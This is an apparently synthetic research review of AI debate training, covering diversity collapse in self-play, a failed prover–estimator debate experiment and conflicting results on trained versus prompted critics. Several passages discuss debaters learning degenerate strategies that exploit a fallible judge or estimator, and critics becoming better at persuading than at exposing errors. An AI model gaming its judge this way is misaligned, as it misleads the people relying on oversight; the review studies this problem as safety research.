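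The narrowing can be hard to see. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a "diversity illusion" as a major cause of collapse, and *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains it as surface variation that hides repetition. For example, a hundred problems about trains, taps and bank accounts may all need the same equation. Similarly, a critic could mention a different line of each solution but make the same complaint about missing justification every time.

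Balduzzi and colleagues have a measure of variety that ignores differences of this kind. Let A be the table of results between players, and let p be the share of each player in an equilibrium mixture. Their effective diversity is

d = pᵀ⌊A⌋₊p

where ⌊A⌋₊ keeps the wins in the table and replaces the losses with zeros. For rock, paper and scissors in equal shares, with 1 point for a win, three of the nine pairings are wins and each has a weight of 1/9, so d = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves d at 1/3. Fifty wordings of one complaint likewise count as one complaint, provided they have the same effect on every proposer.

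If one player beats everyone else, d is 0. Varied strategies aren't valuable in themselves. A critic that always checks the solution and reports the worst flaw it finds has only one strategy, but its critiques will still vary from problem to problem because the flaws differ.

Variety matters most when the most common answer is wrong. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) studies models that train on their own most common answer. If four of five attempts at the letters problem give 128 and one gives the correct answer, 704, this training makes 704 rarer, and eventually there may be no correct attempts left to reinforce. The paper proposes rewarding new lines of reasoning as well as agreement with the majority, which kept more correct alternatives available when the majority was wrong.

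None of these systems trains debaters, and their rewards come from different sources. In Absolute Zero, a model writes and solves programming tasks, and running the code determines whether the answer is right. In SPIRAL, which Kenton and colleagues mention, models play zero-sum games with fixed rules. When rules decide the reward, narrow practice limits what a model learns but can't make a wrong answer win. With a fallible judge, a single misleading routine could win on almost every problem, which would make training more likely to narrow towards it. The remedy in *R-Diverse* also compares problems by turning them into code, which would be difficult to do with arguments about a policy report.

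### A debate that failed to train

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in prover–estimator debate, the protocol meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. They used questions about long stories, and each debate went like this:

1. The debate starts with a claim that a particular answer is correct.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives each of these a probability of being true.
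4. The prover picks one to pursue, ideally the one where the estimator is most wrong, and splits it again.
5. When the debate reaches a simple enough claim, a stronger commercial model acts as an "oracle" and decides whether it is true.

The estimator's penalty for each claim is (y − p)², where p is the probability it assigns to the claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover earns rewards for exposing bad estimates and for making arguments that lead to correct answers. Guan and Hou conclude that the models either "converge to degenerate strategies" that exploit the estimator or settle into equilibria that convey no information.

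There is some evidence that the debates conveyed little information. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities are all close to 0.5 in the transcript that Guan and Hou print. Answering 0.5 is reasonable for a model that can't tell what is true, because the loss is then always 0.25. If the estimator can pick the right side only 60% of the time, its best answers are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an average loss of 0.24. The model would have to learn from that 0.01 improvement despite noise in the oracle's verdicts.

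The evidence that the prover learned to exploit the estimator is much weaker. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so it had hardly changed and hadn't converged on anything. Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

The training runs were also very small. The main experiment used models with one billion parameters and ran for up to 100 iterations. The prover learned only on every fifth iteration, so it had about 20 updates. Runs with three and eight billion parameters went no better, but the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, not just small scale. Yet they list small models, shallow debates and poorly chosen subclaims among the likely causes, and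 they never tested obfuscated arguments. Their experiment shows that a carefully designed reward can have almost no effect when the signal is too noisy to learn from, but it provides little evidence about how debaters would behave after successful training.

### Playing one checkpoint against another

The DeepMind run did change its debaters, and Kenton and colleagues checked how long the debaters kept improving. In self-play, both sides could change while the win rate stayed steady, so the researchers matched proposers and critics from points in training 5% of the run apart, with critiques limited to 100 words.

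Later proposers won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycling. The proposer's accuracy on new problems also levelled off at around 40%.

This is moderate evidence against rapid cycling. In a loop like rock-paper-scissors, each new version keeps beating the one before it, so the gains wouldn't level off. But a slow loop might change so little over 5% of training that noise would hide the difference. Comparing neighbouring versions also can't detect forgetting. To do that, researchers would have to match a proposer from the end of training with critics from every earlier stage, as the StarCraft team did. Even that wouldn't rule out a loop, because training might not have gone all the way round it. Balduzzi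 and colleagues point out that someone who has seen only rock and paper will think rock is simply the worse move.

The test can't show how varied the critiques were, because it records only who won. A critic that finds a different flaw in every wrong solution could have the same win rate as one that repeats the same complaint. The critic may have stopped improving because the proposer left few errors to find, or because the critic had settled on the objections that worked best. The transcripts are more informative than the win rates, and they show that by the end of training critics relied mainly on two kinds of objection.

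Researchers could measure this by attaching a critique of one solution to the solution of another problem and asking the judge to vote again. If critiques win 70% of votes in their original place and 65% after the swap, very little of their persuasiveness depends on the solution they were written about. Removing names and numbers first would keep superficial details from revealing the swap. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether the critiques become more generic during training.

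### Does the critic have to be trained?

If training makes critics narrower, it may be better to give an ordinary model a good prompt instead. The two teams that have compared trained or optimised critics with fixed ones reached different conclusions. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer did no better with a fixed critic than with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, but they report this in a single sentence, without giving figures or saying which model was the critic.

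Arcadia Alignment found that a prompted critic was enough on most questions. Instead of changing any weights, the team wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. It then calculated what would happen if the critic drew ten critiques at random and used the one that most lowered the judge's opinion. The critique ranked k out of 50 by strength gets chosen with probability

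(k/50)¹⁰ − ((k − 1)/50)¹⁰

so the strongest critique comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a critic that picks at random. The proposer likewise chose the solution that held up best against the critic.

When solutions to programming questions were chosen by the judge's opinion alone, stronger selection made the proposer less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, but choosing the strongest critiques made no detectable difference to average accuracy. The same was true of visual puzzles and formal proofs. When the proposer could also reply, its accuracy rose further on the programs and puzzles but fell on the proofs. On the proofs, letting the proposer think longer helped more than debate did.

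| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 28 programming questions, puzzles and formal proofs | A large set of competition maths problems |
| How the proposer improves | Picks the best of up to 20 solutions to each question | Changes its weights over a long training run |
| Fixed critic | The debater model with a prompt | A frozen model |
| Optimised critic | Picks the strongest of ten critiques | Trains alongside the proposer |
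| Critic's private reasoning | None | Allowed, and not counted towards the word limit |
| Fixed critic compared with no critic | Better on programs and proofs | No better, or worse |
| Optimised critic compared with fixed critic | No detectable difference | Better |

The amount of optimisation probably explains much of the disagreement. A proposer that picks among 20 solutions can choose one that the critic happens to handle badly, but it can't reuse a trick on the next question. A proposer in training can reuse tricks, and a frozen critic will never learn to answer them. In an ordinary game, a player that always beats its opponent has nothing left to learn from it, but in debate the player can still learn to exploit the judge. An outclassed critic therefore leaves the proposer roughly where it would be with no critic, which would account for the DeepMind result.

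Arcadia Alignment expects its method to miss habits that carry over between questions, and says its results about optimising the critic aren't conclusive. Picking out the strongest critiques also makes the estimates noisier, so a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The critics also had to start writing without thinking first. They often proposed and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to doubt the critics. A trained critic with time to think might have more of an advantage.

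The fixed critic in that experiment also gave a more reliable signal than a single critique would, because its score for each solution was averaged over all 50 critiques. This reduces the effect of a lucky bluff or a missed error. In a follow-up comment on the post, a researcher analyzed averaging and selection separately. Averaging more critiques helped a lot, while choosing the strongest one helped little except on programming questions where the proposer could reply. In the DeepMind training, each solution usually got one critique, so a frozen critic there would have given a noisier signal.

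Shared weights complicate the DeepMind comparison as well. Training the critic alongside the proposer gives the proposer a stronger opponent, but it also gives the shared model practice at checking solutions. That practice might make the model better at solving problems, even if the stronger opponent contributed nothing. It could also do harm, since Kenton and colleagues warn that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Replacing the critic with a frozen model removes both the opponent's training and the practice, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

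To resolve the disagreement, researchers could train the same proposer on the same problems with the same judge, and change only the critic:

- no critic;
- a frozen copy of the starting model that writes one critique;
- the same frozen copy, with the judge's score averaged over several critiques;
- a critic that trains with its own weights;
- a critic that trains with the proposer's weights.

Researchers should run each version several times and track accuracy throughout training. If the frozen critic helps at first and then stops helping, both teams' findings hold for the amount of optimisation each studied. If averaging several critiques keeps the frozen critic useful, noise was the main problem. If a critic with shared weights does better than a frozen one, but a critic trained with its own weights does not, the benefit comes from practice at checking and not from the opposition.

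A test that needs less compute would apply Arcadia Alignment's sampling method to saved checkpoints from one long run. Choosing the strongest critiques may matter only after training has taught the proposer to get past ordinary ones. People would need to read those critiques to tell whether they had become better at exposing errors or only better at persuading the judge.
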